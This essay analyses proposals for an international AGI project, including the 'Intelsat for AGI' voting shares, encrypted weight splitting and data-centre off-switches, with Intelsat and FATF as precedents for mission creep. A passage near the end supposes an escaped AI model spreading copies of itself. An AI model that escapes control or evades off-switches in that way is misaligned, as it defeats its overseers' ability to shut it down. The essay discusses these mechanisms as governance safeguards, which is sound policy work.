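Other states could still intervene. An American project depends on chips made in Taiwan and on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, so its suppliers could threaten to stop selling unless they got access to the model. The threat would be weaker once the project had all the chips it needed.

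MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world, because its own government could monitor it and take it over. This is somewhat reassuring because private companies lead AI development today. But American law does not require them to report dangerous capabilities, so the government might find out too late.

A group of governments would be harder to stop from seizing control than a single one. It would have more military power and fewer adversaries, and it could include the whole chip supply chain. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a group, because its members could restrain one another. In their simple model, each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to seize control. If a takeover needs four leaders to cooperate, the chance that all four want it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

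That figure holds only if the leaders' intentions are independent. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance of a worldwide turn towards authoritarian politics, in which each leader has an 80% chance of wanting control. Even if each leader's overall chance is still 20%, the chance that all four want control rises to about 4%, roughly 25 times as high. A reader replied to the post with a similar objection. He expected political factions to organise across borders once national elections decided who controlled the project, and he wanted a design that could survive several failures at once.

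### Watching AI and building it

A forum that receives reports, tests models and calls meetings has no AI of its own for its board to command. The argument applies mainly to bodies that would own or build the most powerful systems, such as Belfield's allied joint project or the international monopoly that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss.

A narrow forum could gradually become a world government. A testing centre that kept copies of the models it examined would soon have a collection of the world's most capable systems. A secretariat with the only keys to other people's chips would have a great deal of power, even if it owned none of them. Testers could avoid the first danger by working on the developer's machines and keeping no copies, and governments could avoid the second by holding the keys themselves.

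A forum without its own AI also does nothing by itself to stop a company or country from taking the quick route. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises a plan for governments to meet before that happens. When AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene other countries to draft treaties. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work. The timetable is very optimistic, given that the eleven founders of the Proliferation Security Initiative took three months to agree on non-binding principles.

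### Nine founders and 52% of the votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) accepts that governments might build AGI together and proposes a plan meant to limit what any one of them could do with it. The author calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Five of the nine proposed founders (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) supply essential parts of the chip industry. The author presumes that the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, but China could join later. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

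Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project and would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI for them. Voting power would depend on share ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and companies.

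| Matter | Rule | What the United States could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions, such as hiring staff | More than half the votes | Decide alone |
| Major decisions, such as limits on whom the AI obeys, when to deploy it and changes to the treaty | Two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders | Block alone, but pass only with others |
| Decoding the model's weights, which the founders hold in encrypted parts | Six of the nine founders | Neither decode nor block alone |
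| Shutting down data centres | Leaders of all the founders have access to off-switches | Not prevent it by voting |

The other members could never outvote the United States, even to order a pause, because together they would have at most 48% of the votes. Starting a bigger training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could order one alone if it followed a safety policy that had passed with two-thirds of the votes.

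The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote to pass a major decision. The other eight founders' combined 15 points would be just enough. But countries outside the founding group could hold up to 33 points, so the United States might be able to pass a decision even if all eight objected. The proposal prevents this by requiring the support of six of the nine founders, but its attached draft treaty omits that requirement.

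The omission matters more because some shares carry no votes. Companies could own shares but not vote, and it is unclear from the draft whether countries that only refrain from training could vote. The table shows the American share of the votes in each case, assuming that only voting shares count.

| Who holds the shares | Votes in total | American share | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
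| Countries buy the whole 23%, and every share votes | 100 | 52% | No |
| Countries buy the 23%, but the reserved 10% carries no votes | 90 | 58% | No |
| Companies buy the 23%, and the reserved 10% votes | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies buy the 23%, and the reserved 10% carries no votes | 67 | 78% | Yes |

If companies bought all the shares for sale, the United States could rewrite the draft treaty by itself. Restoring the six-founder rule would prevent this.

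Voting rules also matter less if one member can seize the computers. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and the off-switches are meant to stop the US government from seizing it after the project creates AGI. The switches would have to work before anyone could disconnect them. Splitting the encrypted weights protects a stored model, but a running model normally needs its weights in usable form, and someone who controlled the building might copy them then. The author concedes that the US government might reject the switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

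He expects many of the details to be wrong and is not confident that such a project is desirable. He mainly worries that the arrangement would be very unusual, that bureaucracy could lead to worse decisions, and that the project could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks a software-only intelligence explosion may be fairly muted.

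He also admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries some control. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. MacAskill and Hadshar defend a limited membership by measuring representation in factors of ten. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people takes eight such steps, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion takes about one more. By this measure, excluding more than seven billion people is a small loss, but few of those people would agree.

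They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The difference is large, but 31% support does not rule out authoritarian rule, especially in a project where one country has most of the votes.

### The original Intelsat

A dominant country will sometimes give up its majority, as the United States did in the first Intelsat. Congress committed the country to a global satellite system in August 1962. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space and influence in developing countries. It negotiated with a small group of allies and reached an interim agreement in 1964.

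The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States 61.0% of the votes (Forethought's history gives 60.1%). New members could take no more than 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%. To approve budgets, large contracts and other listed matters, the United States needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so at least one European member had to agree. If a deadlock over certain decisions lasted 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5, which those three countries could supply on their own. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

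The interim agreement set a target of 1 January 1970 for permanent terms to take effect. Talks began in February 1969, but members did not agree on a text until May 1971, and it came into force on 12 February 1973, three years late. The old terms continued until then, so the delay extended American control. The permanent treaty, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), capped any board member's share of the votes at 40%. It also let the board overrule its largest shareholder if no more than three members were opposed.

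Washington accepted this partly because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. It gave up later influence in exchange for speed and early control. With AGI the lead might grow instead, as Forethought acknowledges, and the United States would then have less reason to keep its promise.

The AGI proposal calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The draft does not specify what happens if talks on those terms fail. A three-year delay like the original Intelsat's could leave the other founders bargaining with a country that no longer needed them.

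Intelsat stayed within its limits. Its treaty confined it to communications satellites and barred military use of its specialised services, and armed forces built their own systems. From the 1970s it lost some business to domestic and regional satellites, and in the 1990s it lost more to fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001. Competition probably did as much as the treaty to limit it, because a country that disliked Intelsat could launch a satellite or lay a cable. A project with a monopoly on AGI would face no such competition.

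### Growing by small steps

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how a body can expand without winning any sudden advantage. The G7 created it in July 1989 to deal with money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing in October 2001, the month after the September 11 attacks, according to LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. It later added the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It had 37 member countries but was evaluating over 200 jurisdictions, according to Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Terrorist financing watchdog tracks Pakistan, Mongolia*. In 2019 the UN Security Council made one of FATF's principles on terrorist financing binding on every state, according to FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history.

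Expiry dates did not prevent this. Governments repeatedly renewed the task force's temporary mandate, including for a record eight years in 2004 (BFSB, *FATF Renews Mandate*, 2004). *Financial Action Task Force Mandate*, a scholarly commentary, calls it "overtly temporary" but says it worked like a permanent body. A speaker told ministers, in a text FATF published, that it had "evolved from a temporary forum to a continuing public and political commitment". In April 2019 ministers removed the time limit (FATF, 2019).

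After thirty years the task force still dealt only with illicit finance, and it had no police or courts. At that rate, a narrow body would take a very long time to become a world government. But catastrophic AI risk touches more subjects than money laundering does. A forum that began with escaped models could reasonably ask to oversee chip factories, then laboratories that make DNA, then power grids and online speech. Governments might find each request sensible without ever having agreed to give one body all of these powers.

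### Would the safeguards survive an emergency?

A closed list of powers would limit the forum to what its charter names, so each of those steps would require a public decision. How well this limit works depends on who can change the list. Because the task force has no treaty, ministers could widen its mandate with a declaration. Intelsat's permanent terms needed the approval of two-thirds of its members. A forum founded informally to save time would be as easy to expand as the task force, so its founders might require every member's parliament to approve any new power. That would also delay useful changes, perhaps by years.

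Expiry dates work better if a power lapses unless governments renew it. Intelsat's interim terms did not lapse this way. The task force's history suggests that governments will usually renew a body they find useful, but a separate vote on each power would at least make them consider each one. Before those votes, auditors chosen by non-member countries could report on whether the forum had exceeded its list, though only governments could end any abuse the auditors found.

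Exit rights give members a way to resist. Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice, and the government in Taiwan did so in 1976, according to the United Nations Treaty Series. A country could realistically leave a forum that shares warnings, because it would still have its own laws and developers. A small member would find it much harder to leave an AGI monopoly, because it would lose access to the technology. The United States might find it easy, since half the computing power would already be there. Exit rights would therefore restrain an AGI monopoly less than a forum, even though members would have more to fear from the monopoly.

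A narrow body would find it hardest to stay narrow in an emergency. Within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, the task force had taken on a second subject and the Security Council had ordered every state to change its criminal law. Governments have reversed neither decision. Suppose an escaped model is spreading and only one laboratory has a system that can find its copies. Governments might ask the forum to run that system, even though the forum's charter forbade it from owning AI. They might be right to ask, since more people could die if the forum refused than if it broke the rule.

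Planning for that request would be safer. The charter could leave the defensive system with the laboratory and its government, and limit the forum to telling them where to look. If governments insisted on giving the forum control, the charter could end that control after 30 days unless all nine members voted to renew it. Renewal would pass 91% of the time if each member independently had a 99% chance of still thinking the power necessary, but only 13% of the time if each had an 80% chance. The vote would not protect anyone, however, if the system had already made the forum too strong to disobey.

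A rule against owning frontier systems is therefore more important than the others, and the founders can reinforce it by not giving the forum a large data centre. A laboratory could copy a finished model to the forum in a few hours, but the forum could not run many copies of it. Members who wanted to change that would have to buy or lend the forum thousands of chips, which would take time and be hard to hide from the countries that had voted against it.
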